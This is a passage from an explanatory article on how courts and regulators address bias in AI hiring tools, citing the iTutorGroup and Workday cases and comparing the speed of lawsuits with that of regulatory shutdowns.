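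Applicants can bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. They must first show that a particular practice, such as the ranking tool, causes a significant difference between groups. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

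If the applicants win, a court can forbid the practice and order the employer to hire people or give them back pay. Hiring and back pay can remedy past decisions, which a shutdown can't do. The court also decides, for that case only, which differences between groups are acceptable. These laws don't cover hallucination itself, although a false statement in an applicant's AI-written summary could matter if such errors affected one group more than others.

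The easiest cases are those where the fault is in one place. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022 because its software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. An applicant exposed the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. A programmer could find and delete such a rule in minutes. The company settled in 2023 and agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants.

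Bias takes far longer to prove when it doesn't come from an explicit rule. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, after more than 100 employers that used its system had rejected him. In May 2025, a federal judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. The ruling came 27 months after he sued and did not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it does.

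Federal agencies have stepped back from such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Individuals can still sue, but an applicant who sees only her own rejection will struggle to get the figures an agency could demand.

### Hours, weeks and years

Commerce stopped Fable 5 within hours and the Italian authority stopped ChatGPT within about a day, so regulators can move fast when the law lets them act before proving their whole case. Both orders were also easy to carry out, because a company can cut off access for everyone, or for one country, without finding the faulty outputs. By contrast, the iTutorGroup settlement came more than a year after the lawsuit, and the FTC's order against Rite Aid came long after the system was out of use.

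A US judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within days, or a preliminary injunction that lasts until the trial. But the person asking for an injunction normally has to show that she will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. An applicant rejected by the warehouse tool would need the selection rates to show that she will probably win, and the possibility of back pay usually counts against a claim of irreparable harm.

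To stop biased systems sooner, an authority would have to act on weaker evidence. If it relied on a single week's figures, it would sometimes stop a fair hiring tool and send the employer back to recruiters who may themselves be biased. Such evidence could reasonably justify a milder order, such as requiring the employer to keep all its records and have recruiters review rejected applicants until enough data had come in.
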